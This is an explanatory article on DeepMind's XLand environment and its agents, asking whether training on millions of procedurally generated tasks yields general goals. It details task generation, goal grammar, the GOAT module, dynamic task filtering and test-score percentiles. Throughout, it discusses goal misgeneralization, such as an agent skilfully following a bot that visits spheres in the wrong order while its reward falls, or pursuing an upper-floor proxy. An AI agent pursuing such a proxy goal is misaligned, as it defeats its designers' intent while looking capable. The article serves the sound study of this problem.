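# XLand, its successors and generated worlds: does training on millions of tasks give an agent general goals?

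## General goals, broad heuristics and why the two are hard to tell apart

XLand is a simulated 3D environment in which software agents play games with coloured blocks, balls and one another. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented it in July 2021 together with agents that had trained on millions of its tasks, and tested those agents on games they had never played. Earlier game-playing programs such as AlphaZero had to train from scratch for every new game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) made a claim about capability, which leaves open whether such agents also have general goals. An agent might do well on unfamiliar games because it adopts whatever goal it is given, because it has learned habits that work in almost every game, or because it pursues something else that has so far always coincided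 with the goal. Researchers have since built agents that discover hidden rules during play, and video models that generate whole worlds on request, and the same question applies to both.

### Agents, rewards and tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, the environment changes in response, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action; in XLand it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights over a great many episodes, an episode being one run from start to finish, so as to raise the total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this total the return and shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

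$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In XLand, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each time step at which its goal holds and 0 for every other step. Without discounting, its return is the number of steps at which the goal held.

Reward affects the policy only during training, by changing the weights. Once training stops, the network maps observations to actions without using the reward function, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). An accurate account of the reward therefore describes how the agent was trained, but does not by itself tell us what the agent will do in a new environment.

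A task is a single problem for an agent to solve. In XLand, it consists of a world, a game and the policies of any other players. Nobody can design millions of tasks by hand, so DeepMind used procedural generation, in which an algorithm assembles worlds and games from building blocks and rules. This also guards against rote learning, because an agent that faces a new level in every episode cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

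Researchers test whether an agent's learning carries over to new tasks by holding some tasks out of training. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on everything the generator can produce. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training or practice on the test tasks. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues organised *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) around this condition. They also distinguish test levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels from those drawn from a different one. A new maze from the same generator has walls in new places, but it may well share with the training mazes every regularity that the generator's settings impose.

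### A goal that arrives as input

Most game-playing agents have one fixed reward function. An agent with a goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input, and its reward depends on that goal. Murphy writes such a policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in situation s under goal g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent for many goals to Kaelbling's 1993 work. It traces the single goal-conditioned policy to the "universal value function approximators" of 2015. In XLand, every observation includes the stated goal, such as "be near the purple sphere", but not the reward.

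The intended goal of an XLand agent is to fulfil whatever goal it is given, rather than to reach a particular state of the world, such as being near purple spheres. Let h(g) be the goal that the agent actually pursues when its input contains g. The designers want h(g) = g for every g. A proxy goal is a different h that earned about the same reward in training, and it may depend heavily on g. For example, an agent that walks up to the object in its goal and faces it fulfils "be near the purple sphere" and "see the purple sphere" equally well, and it clearly uses its input. But it fails on "see the purple sphere without being near it". Evidence that an agent responds to its stated goal is therefore not enough to show that it pursues that goal.

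### Failures of ability and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on two concepts. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well there (the paper calls this part provisional). Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model already performs well, without tuning, when viewed as pursuing that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

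The running example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in an environment where an expert bot often showed the way. When the agent's view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of ability. When the expert is replaced with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully around the obstacles while its reward falls below zero. In this second case, the agent has kept its ability to navigate but not the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order.

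The reward in this example was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user supplies only imperfectly captures what they want. It illustrates misgeneralization with an agent that goes to where a coin used to be instead of to the coin. XLand is fairly well suited to studying misgeneralization because its reward is 1 exactly when the stated goal holds, so if an agent pursues something else, a faulty reward is not the explanation.

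The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model leads to fewer mistakes, but if the component that scores plans is systematically biased, it also makes the agent more effective at bringing about the wrong outcome.

### Three hypotheses about a high score

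Suppose an agent scores well, zero-shot, on tasks outside its training. At least three hypotheses fit:

- Goal pursuit: the agent pursues the stated goal, whatever it is.
- Heuristics: the agent runs behaviours that usually pay. The situation triggers them; the agent does not work them out from the goal.
- Proxy: the agent pursues some other goal, which coincided with the stated goal in every test.

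The heuristics hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the announcement of XLand, itself describes "general, heuristic behaviours" and acknowledges that intentionality is hard to pinpoint. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference between heuristics and goals with evolution. A plant is not trying to achieve anything; it carries out responses that natural selection kept because they tended to work. People have such responses too, but they also search for actions that will lead to an outcome they want, and so do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

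*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a formal criterion for judging from behaviour whether a policy pursues a goal. The criterion compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in an episode. One is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each with its own reward function, and the other is a mixture of "devices", policies with no goal behind them. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if the agent mixture gives the observed trajectories the higher probability on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), and the test reward is low. The result depends on which goals and devices one considers plausible beforehand.

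Hubinger and colleagues would not accept a purely behavioural answer, because for them whether a system optimizes depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Shah and colleagues don't require an internal representation of a goal. By their definition, a set of heuristics large enough to respond correctly to every stated goal is consistent with the intended goal. The disagreement matters less for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones, where an agent that searches may find a new way to reach the goal, while an agent that relies on heuristics may have none that applies.

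### The purple sphere

An invented example shows what it takes to tell the hypotheses apart. The stated goal is "be near the purple sphere". Each training world has a ground floor and a ramp up to a small platform, the upper floor, where the sphere always lies. The sphere does not move during an episode, and the platform is so small that standing on it is equivalent to being near the sphere. Everything else, including the walls, the lighting and the position of the ramp, varies from world to world. An episode lasts 100 steps, the climb takes 20, and rewards are not discounted.

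Suppose this training produces three agents. The first pursues the stated goal. The second follows two heuristics, "climb any ramp in view" and "with nothing left to climb, stay beside any object within reach, or wander if there is none". The third pursues the proxy goal "be on the upper floor". In a new world with the sphere upstairs, each agent climbs for 20 steps, stays on the platform and collects a reward of 80.

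Moving the sphere to the ground floor, in plain sight and ten steps from the start, should make the three agents behave differently. The goal-pursuing agent walks to the sphere and earns a reward of 90. The proxy agent climbs to the empty platform and stays there, for a reward of about 0. The heuristic agent also climbs, because it sees a ramp, but it wanders once it's on the platform because there is no object to stay beside. It may fall off the edge and reach the sphere by accident, so its reward should vary a good deal from world to world. Replacing the ramp with some loose blocks could distinguish the heuristic agent from the proxy agent more clearly. An agent that is trying to reach the upper floor should build a way up if it can, while the heuristic agent would have nothing to trigger its climb.

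It matters that the purple sphere is in plain sight, because in training purple spheres were always upstairs. An agent whose goal is to be near one, but which cannot see it, has good reason to look upstairs first. Going up the ramp would then be a sensible search based on an outdated belief.

The test with the sphere upstairs does not change the odds between the three hypotheses, because all three predict a reward of 80 with the same confidence and the ratio of their likelihoods is therefore 1. Testing ten thousand more worlds with the sphere upstairs would not change the odds either, though it would show that the agent's climbing is robust.

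Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the condition exactly. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal R, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such a level gives no training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy, and it is just as uninformative when researchers use it as a test. A distinguishing task is one in which the two goals earn different rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws the consequence for training. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, and the training process may return any capable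 agent that does best in those situations, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. "May" is all that follows. Which agent actually emerges depends on the network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and on chance.

The same thing happens in image classification. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left. Position and shape predict the label equally well, so test pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which one the network uses.

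Moving the sphere is not a conclusive test either. If the agent fails to reach it on the ground floor, the agent may simply never have learned to approach objects there. To check, one could place a black cube on the ground floor, give the agent the goal "be near the black cube", and see whether it gets there. If the agent does reach the moved sphere, that rules out "be on the upper floor" as its goal, but not "be near something purple". Each task rules out only the proxies that conflict with the intended goal in that task, so the experimenter has to think of a proxy in advance or happen to choose a task that exposes it. Designing such tasks also requires control over individual features of a world. Kirk and colleagues criticize purely procedural benchmarks for lacking this control and recommend combining random generation with factors that the experimenter can set.

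### Why a vast number of tasks looked like the remedy

DeepMind's announcement attributes the narrowness of earlier agents largely to a lack of training data, where each "data point" is a whole task. More tasks might also favour the intended goal, because each feature that varies independently of the goal breaks a coincidence on which some proxy relied. If the sphere is on the ground floor in half of the training worlds, the upstairs proxy averages 40 and goal pursuit averages 85, so training will push hard against the proxy. If the sphere is downstairs in only one world out of a hundred, the averages are 79.2 and 80.1, and imperfect training might never close so small a gap.

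Unlike training on a single goal, training on varied stated goals pushes an agent to take the goal into account. The same world can come with "be near the purple sphere" in one episode and "be near the black cube" in the next, and if the objects are far apart, no behaviour that ignores the goal can do well in both. An agent also can't learn a separate trick for each of billions of possible tasks. The rule "find out what the goal is and bring it about" covers them all, and one might expect training to arrive at it because it is the most compact solution that works. Shah and colleagues also list more diverse training data first among their suggested remedies for goal misgeneralization.

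If the sphere is upstairs in every world, training on a million worlds does not distinguish an agent that seeks the sphere from one that goes upstairs. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. Langosco and colleagues count diversity among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent memorises moves and fails in a new setting, so it lacks the robust ability to pursue even the wrong goal. Preventing goal misgeneralization takes diversity in the features that separate the intended goal from its proxies. Training on one kind of choice also does not determine how an agent will make another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train maze agents to reach a single goal object and then place two objects in the maze; nothing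 in the training objective fixes which one the agent should prefer. XLand's designers varied layouts, objects, goals and co-players widely, but deliberately kept the controls, the physics and the small set of building blocks constant.

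## How XLand generates tasks and trains agents on them

Training can break a coincidence between the stated goal and a proxy only if the task generator is able to vary the feature that links them. Stooke and colleagues write an XLand task as

$$x = (w,\ (g_1,\dots,g_n),\ (\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n)),$$

where $w$ is the world, $g_i$ is the goal of player $i$, and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_n$ are the policies of the other players. Player 1 is the agent in training.

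### Worlds

A world is the starting state of the simulation: the terrain, the objects and their positions, and the players with their equipment. The terrain is a grid of tiles inside four walls. Flat tiles come in six heights, and ramps connect the heights. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse picks a grid cell, chooses a tile for it at random, rules out tiles that no longer fit in the remaining cells, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. The generator also stretches the tiles, changes the lighting and sometimes mirrors the layout.

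Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow), four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab) and various sizes. To place an object, the generator computes a probability for each spot on the map from the spot's position, height and tile type, and from a random code drawn for that object. Because the code is random, the purple sphere may tend to lie on high ground in one world and on low ground in another, and no colour or shape should favour high ground overall. The purple-sphere example in the previous section lacked this variation.

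Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, even if it is rolling. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds. The target then reappears where it started the episode.

The team used an evolutionary algorithm to create worlds that are hard to navigate. They trained a separate agent on a single goal, being near a yellow cube, in a set of worlds that at first contained only an open room. At regular intervals, the algorithm mutated one of the worlds and had the agent play the new version 100 times. It added the new world to the set if the agent earned a reward in at least one but fewer than half of these episodes, and removed it once the agent's results no longer met that condition. As the agent improved, the worlds came to include long routes, forks, narrow ledges and hidden objects.

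Stooke and colleagues took worlds from every stage of this process, mirrored some, randomized object positions and added layouts with central islands and door-like bottlenecks. Randomizing the positions is useful for goal generality because worlds evolved to make a yellow cube hard to find could otherwise teach an agent that yellow objects are usually out of sight.

### Games and the goal grammar

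The grammar builds goals from atomic predicates, statements about the current state of the world that are either true or false. There are four relations:

- *near*: two things are at most a metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall);
- *on*: a player or object touches the top of a floor of a given colour;
- *see*: for a player, something appears in its field of view; for an object, an unobstructed line connects its centre to that of the other thing;
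- *hold*: a player is carrying an object.

These relations yield 212 predicates when applied to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and the coloured floors: 18 with *hold*, 54 with *near*, 74 with *see* and 66 with *on*. (The paper's text lists five floor colours, but its list of predicates has six, and only six give a total of 212.) No goal involves a slab. Every predicate also has a negation, such as "the opponent does not see me".

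Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. In the tasks that DeepMind generated for evaluation, a goal has at most three options of at most three predicates each; the proposals for training came from a similar procedure. Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is then

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

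The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is fulfilled.

Take a two-option goal adapted from the paper: "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it". Here it is in three states of the world:

| State of the world | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
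| The agent holds the purple sphere, far from the yellow one. An empty-handed opponent is in view. | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1, 1) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent has carried the purple sphere to the yellow one. The opponent, still empty-handed, has gone out of sight. | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 0, 1) = 0 | 1 |
| The agent has dropped the purple sphere and stayed by the yellow one. The opponent is back in view, empty-handed. | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |

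In the top row, three of the goal's four distinct predicates are true but the reward is still 0, so the agent gets no partial credit. Between the second state and the third, the option that is true changes but the reward does not. If the agent had kept the purple sphere when the opponent returned, both options would be true, and the reward would be 1 rather than 2.

A game gives each player a goal. In hide and seek, each goal is a single predicate: "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider. Players know only their own goals, so to anticipate an opponent, an agent has to infer the opponent's goal from its behaviour.

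Stooke and colleagues measure how much players' goals conflict by listing the possible combinations of true and false predicates and keeping those in which at least one player earns a reward. Competitiveness is the fraction of these in which some players earn a reward and others don't. Suppose one player must hold the yellow sphere and the other must be near the yellow pyramid. Three of the four combinations reward at least one player, and one of those rewards both, so competitiveness is 2/3. Random sampling almost never produced a fully competitive game, so the generator starts from a random game and edits it, for instance by negating a predicate or copying an option from one player to the other, until competitiveness is close to a chosen target.

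Co-players can change the problem an agent faces even when the world and game stay the same. If the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere and the co-player takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player instead tags the agent on sight, the agent's best option may be to hide or to tag first.

### What the large numbers count

There are 424 goals with a single predicate, including negations, and combining predicates produces many more. With three options of three predicates each and about 200 predicates to choose from, Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10^18 goals and more than 10^37 two-player games. They treat goals that reward the same states as the same goal, and they assume that the predicates can be satisfied independently. They also estimate that there are over 10^16 layouts of 9 by 9 tiles in which a player can move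 freely around at least half of the area, not counting different starting positions for objects and players.

These counts describe what the generator could produce, and the agents trained on far less. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made 3.4 million distinct tasks, over 200 billion steps. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so agents averaged roughly 65 episodes per task. There were about 850 tasks per world, so the agents saw much more variety in games than in worlds.

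Neither set of numbers measures how many proxies the training could rule out. For instance, adding a third option to every two-option goal creates an enormous number of new goals but may not rule out any more proxies.

### What the agent receives and how GOAT uses it

At every step the agent receives a 72 by 96 pixel image from its own viewpoint, readings about its movement and whatever it is holding, its previous action and its goal. The network receives the goal as a table of numerical codes, though DeepMind describes it as text. In the table, 1 marks a predicate, −1 a negated predicate and 0 an empty slot. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn to read, and nobody can give it a goal that doesn't fit the table. The agent chooses among 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, looking up or down, grabbing and using its gadget.

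The agent does not receive the reward as an input, so it has to work out from what it sees whether its goal is satisfied. One component that helps compute the weight updates does receive the last reward, but it does not affect which action the agent chooses. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, about 13 seconds of play, is worth 37% of an immediate one. Training therefore favours agents that reach their goal quickly.

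The policy network has a component designed for goals of this form, the goal-attention module or GOAT. It works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, summarises what the agent has observed so far. It does not receive the goal.
2. A predictor estimates from this summary which of the goal's predicates are true at the moment. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers.
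3. An attention mechanism uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of the summary. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option.
4. For each of these results, the network estimates a value, the return that the agent would get if it concentrated on that option (or on the whole goal) until the end of the episode.
5. GOAT blends the results, giving most weight to the one with the highest value, and the blend determines the action.

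Suppose the estimates, on the network's internal scale, are 0.4 for the whole goal, 0.3 for option 1 and 0.6 for option 2. Each weight is proportional to $e^{v/0.1}$, where $v$ is the estimate, so the weights are about 11%, 4% and 84%. The agent therefore acts almost as if option 2 were its entire goal. If the co-player takes away the object that option 2 requires, the estimate for option 2 should fall, and the weights shift to another option.

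The estimates in this example are also inconsistent with one another. An agent that can earn reward in two ways can always ignore one of them, so for an optimal policy the value of the whole goal is at least as high as the value of any option:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(\hat g_i).$$

The value of the whole goal can be higher than the value of any single option, because the agent may do best by switching between options partway through. Additional training losses pull the estimate for the whole goal towards the blended estimate, which encourages the network to satisfy this inequality.

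GOAT is designed to split a goal into options and estimate the value of each one separately. An agent switching from one option to another is therefore weaker evidence of learned goal pursuit than the same behaviour would be in a generic network. The estimates also predict how much reward the agent's own policy will get, so they could be accurate even if that policy is made up of heuristics.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

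Many randomly drawn tasks provide little to learn from, because the agent either never reaches a rewarding state or already does well. Dynamic task generation filters them. For each proposed task, the system runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. If $R$ is the agent's return and $R_c$ that of the control policy, the system accepts the task only if all three of these conditions hold:

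- the task is not too easy: $\Pr[R > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$;
- the task is not too hard: $\Pr[R > R_c + m_>] > m_{>\text{cont}}$;
- random actions do not suffice: $\mathbb{E}[R_c] < m_{\text{cont}}$.

Stooke and colleagues give the example thresholds $m_s = 450$, $m_{\text{solved}} = 0.1$, $m_> = 2$, $m_{>\text{cont}} = 0.9$ and $m_{\text{cont}} = 5$. With ten episodes per policy, a task passes only if the agent never scores above 450, the agent beats the control policy by more than 2 every time, and random actions earn less than 5 on average.

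Suppose the goal is to put the black pyramid on the orange floor. The agent's returns over ten episodes range from 12 to 200, and those of the random control policy from 0 to 6, with an average of 1.2. The system accepts the task because the agent never exceeds 450, its worst episode beats the control policy's best by 6, and the control policy's average is below 5. If the agent had earned nothing in one episode, the system would have rejected the task as too hard, because the agent must beat the control policy in more than 90% of episodes and would have done so in only nine of the ten. A single return of 600 would have made the task too easy.

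The filter selects tasks by difficulty, not by whether they distinguish the stated goal from a proxy. The earlier proxy agent, which always heads for the upper floor, earns about 0 whenever the purple sphere is downstairs, so with these thresholds the system would reject the tasks that could correct it. Once the agent regularly scores above 450 with the sphere upstairs, the system rejects those tasks too. That leaves tasks on which the proxy earns a moderate score, and some of them may reward an agent for following the stated goal more closely. The paper's experiments on the filter measure only how well agents score, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

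### Self reward-play

Even with suitable tasks, an agent at the start of training rarely stumbles on a rewarding state, and ordinary reward can make it timid. The agent cannot observe its reward, so whenever it moves something it risks ruining a state that was already paying. For the first two generations of agents, DeepMind therefore used a different reward, which it called self reward-play:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|.$$

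The agent gets a reward of 1 for making its goal true, then 1 for making it false again, and so on. With each change, the discount factor drops to 0 for that step, so the agent learns to make the next change as fast as possible, ignoring later ones.

If two agents have the goal of being near the purple sphere and both reach it at step 100, their rewards depend on what they do next. One stays there until step 900 and collects 801 under the ordinary reward and 1 under self reward-play. The other steps in or out of range every ten steps and collects about 400 under the ordinary reward and 81 under self reward-play. The second agent gets a lot of practice at changing whether its goal holds, but it is not trying to keep the goal fulfilled. DeepMind thus trained the first two generations towards a different goal from the one it ultimately wanted, in order to raise participation, the share of tasks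 in which the agent earns any reward.

### Populations and generations

The best filter thresholds change as an agent improves and aren't known in advance. Population-based training searches for them by running several agents in parallel, each with its own weights, thresholds and learning rate. After an initial period, the system compares the agents every 100 million steps on validation tasks that are separate from the training tasks and the final test.

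In the first two generations, the comparison used participation. From the third generation on, it used normalised scores, which are an agent's return in each game divided by DeepMind's estimate of the best obtainable return. The comparison used the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of each agent's scores. An agent does at least as well as its 10th-percentile score in about nine games out of ten. If agent A was no worse than agent B at any of the three percentiles and its total was more than 1% higher, the system could overwrite B with a copy of A and then change some of the copy's settings at random. An agent that excelled in some games but failed in many others would therefore not displace a more even one.

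Agents improved faster when DeepMind periodically started again with new networks. It trained five generations in this way. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next and also joined the pool of co-players, which at the outset contained only a player that does nothing and one that acts at random. For its first 4 billion steps, a new agent learned both from reward and by distillation, in which an additional loss pulls its action probabilities towards the teacher's:

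$$\ell_t = (1 - r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The factor $(1 - r_{t-1})$ switches the loss off whenever the goal held at the previous step. The new agent therefore imitates how its teacher reaches a rewarding state but not what the teacher does after that. This was especially useful in the third generation, where the new agent had the ordinary reward but its teacher had been trained to undo a goal as soon as it was reached.

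From the third generation on, agents trained in more competitive games against stronger co-players, with fewer options to choose from and more predicates to change before they received any reward. The filters and the selection among agents caused these changes, although the designers had set no targets for these properties.

### How much each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by ablation, removing parts and training again. For the early phase, they trained agents from scratch. With both dynamic task generation and self reward-play, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. Removing either one reduced participation significantly. With neither, and without the special discounting, the agents learned no meaningful policy.

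The later-phase tests used a set-up similar to the third generation, trained agents for 20 billion steps and compared their 10th-percentile normalised scores. Replacing population-based training with a simple sweep over eight agents reduced the best agent's score by about 20%. Replacing GOAT with a simpler network as well reduced it by about another 30%. In a separate run, removing only dynamic task generation reduced the score by about 65% relative to the full method, so the three percentages cannot be added together.

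DeepMind also tested whether starting a new generation was worthwhile. It kept training the fourth generation and found that the fifth overtook it given the same amount of training.

The large effect of dynamic task generation suggests that a vast task space helps little unless the agent meets tasks it can learn from. But all of these experiments measure how much reward agents earn, and none tests whether a component makes an agent more likely to pursue the stated goal rather than a proxy. They also don't compare the same agent trained with the same method on, say, a thousand games and on a million, which would most directly test the benefit of millions of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which presents the successor to these agents, does study the effect of the training pool's size and complexity. Its method keeps an extended version of the filter but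 drops population-based training.

### What never varied in training

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed in the Alignment Newsletter, as a rule of thumb, that a trained agent will cope with new values of a feature if and only if that feature varied in training. He called this a first-order effect rather than a strict law. If it is roughly right, we should expect the agents to fail when features that XLand held constant change. A proxy goal that matches the intended one only while those features stay constant could also survive training.

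The physics never changed. Objects differed in size but had similar physical properties, and the controls and gadgets always worked the same way. Shah predicted that the agents would fail in any environment that didn't look very much like XLand, and argued that they had learned general strategies for one class of games rather than for solving problems.

The vocabulary was small and fixed. Shah gives "move all the pyramids near each other" as an example of a goal outside it, since the agents had never encountered the word "all". But if a world contains one black, one purple and one yellow pyramid, as DeepMind's evaluation worlds do, three *near* predicates joined by "and" describe the same outcome and fit into a single option. The agents could not take in the general instruction, which would also apply to a world with seven pyramids.

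The reward for every goal depends only on the current state, not on how it came about, so the grammar cannot express "first the black cube, then the yellow one", "without ever touching the purple sphere" or "move it yourself". An agent whose goal is to have two objects near each other earns the same reward whether it pushes them together itself or a co-player happens to do so. The grammar also cannot express visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which is the goal in the previous section's main example of goal misgeneralization.

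The goal also stayed the same throughout each episode, so in training, an agent that read its goal once and stuck to it would earn as much reward as one that kept checking it.

Finally, ramps led to every area that an agent had to reach, so it never needed to build a way up. An agent could also get out of every region, even after jumping down from a ledge. Checking for a way out before jumping therefore never affected whether an agent could get back, so an agent that jumped whenever the goal object lay below had no reason to learn to check.

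## Scores on XLand tasks kept out of training

The main test varied the worlds, games and co-players but kept most of what was constant in training, including the physics and the vocabulary of goals.

### How the test set was made

Stooke and colleagues wanted the test to include fully competitive games, so they sorted games into buckets by competitiveness and by balance, a measure of how even the game is between the players, and took the same number from each bucket. Within each bucket, they spread the games evenly over the number of options and predicates. They removed games in which the agent's goal always holds or can never hold, because every policy does equally well in them.

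Each test world contains twelve objects, one for every combination of colour and shape. When the goal is to be near the purple sphere, the other eleven are distractions, so an agent that always walked to the closest object would rarely succeed.

The team randomly matched games with worlds to get 1,678 pairs, then combined each pair with seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player does nothing and one acts at random. The other five are agents from earlier phases of the project that had trained on simpler versions of the tasks, such as games with a single predicate. The final agent had never trained with these five. The total somewhat overstates the variety of the test, since each pair appears seven times.

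### How new the test tasks were

During training, the system rejected any proposed game that matched a test game, even if they matched only after object colours were swapped. It also rejected any world that matched a test world. According to the paper's main text, games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set were excluded from the validation set, but the appendix describing the procedure gives no minimum distance. A training game could therefore be very similar to a test game.

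The paper's measure of distance shows how similar a training game can be to a test game. The distance between two goals is the fraction of all true/false combinations of the predicates for which only one of the goals gives a reward. The distance between two games is the average of these goal distances over the players. For example, a test game might give the agent the goal "hold the purple sphere", while a training game gives it "hold the purple sphere, or be near the yellow cube and see the opponent". The opponent's goal is the same in both. The three predicates have eight true/false combinations, and the agent's two goals disagree only when the agent is near the cube and sees the opponent without holding the sphere. The agent's goals are therefore 1/8 apart and the games 1/16 apart, and the rule allows the training game.

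The rule also applies to whole games. A game consists of every player's goal, but an agent sees only its own. Hide and seek was absent from training, but Stooke and colleagues note that agents did train on games in which their own goal was to see the other player and the other player had a goal other than hiding. A seeker in the test therefore received a familiar input but had not trained against an opponent trying to hide.

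Something similar holds for worlds, many of which came from the evolutionary process described in the previous section. The rule allows a world to be used for training and its mutated copy for testing, or the reverse. In the terms of Kirk and colleagues, the test tasks came from roughly the same distribution as the tasks proposed for training. They are a fair test of whether agents had memorised particular games, but a weak test of whether agents relied on proxies that depend on regularities of the generator.

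### Normalised score percentiles

Returns from different games are hard to compare. An agent might hold a goal for 850 of the 900 steps in an easy game, while 150 steps would be excellent in a hard one. The normalised score from the previous section corrects for this by relating the agent's return to an estimate of the best obtainable one:

$$\text{normalised score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}_w[R_\pi]}{\max_{\pi'} \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}_w[R_{\pi'}]}$$

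Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over worlds, $c$ ranges over the co-players and their goals, and $\pi'$ ranges over a set of reference agents. Both $c$ and $\pi'$ can also be random mixtures. The numerator is the agent's reward against the co-players that are worst for it. The denominator, called the Nash value in game theory, is the highest reward that a mixture of reference agents can guarantee itself, whatever co-players it faces.

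Sorting the games from the lowest normalised score to the highest gives the percentiles. Take an invented test of eleven games, so that each game falls exactly on a multiple of ten. These are the six lowest:

| Percentile | Agent's goal | Reference return | Agent's return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the black pyramid is on the white floor | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | the yellow sphere is near the purple cube | 200 | 150 | 75% |
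| 20 | hold the purple sphere, unseen by the opponent | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 30 | see the opponent | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 40 | be near the black cube | 850 | 850 | 100% |
| 50 | hold the yellow cube | 500 | 600 | 120% |

The agent's participation is 91% (10 out of 11), its 10th percentile is 75%, and its median is 120%. An extra 45 steps of reward would raise the raw average by the same amount in any of these games, but would raise the normalised score by 30 percentage points in the pyramid game and only about 5 in the black cube game.

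The table stops at the median because the metric uses only percentiles 0 to 50. An agent that excels at five of the eleven games and earns nothing in the other six would have a column of zeros. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every one of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more, so in many pairs neither agent counts as better. The percentiles also don't track individual games. An agent can improve at every percentile while getting worse at a particular game, as long as another game takes its place in the ranking.

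A score can exceed 100% because the denominator is an estimate based on the best mixture of reference agents, not a true maximum. An agent in the reference set could never beat the best mixture of that set, but DeepMind kept the set fixed for the final test so that it could compare generations, and the new agents were not in it. In the last row of the table, the new agent does better than any mixture of the older ones. A score of 120% means 20% better than the best mixture of reference agents, and the best possible policy might still earn far more.

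### What the final agent scored

The best agent of the fifth generation participated in 95% of the test tasks. Its normalised score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. After two generations, participation had been 91%, and the scores had been 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median, so agents later improved mostly by keeping their goals fulfilled for longer, especially in the games they found hardest.

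The remaining 5% were tasks in which no agent ever earned a reward. Stooke and colleagues examined them and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. Nearly all of them require the agent to make its co-player stand on a certain floor or hold an object, and the agent cannot force either. In one other task, a physics bug put the object outside the reachable area. With these tasks removed, participation is 100%. DeepMind called the exceptions "a handful" in its announcement, though 5% of 11,746 tasks is nearly 590.

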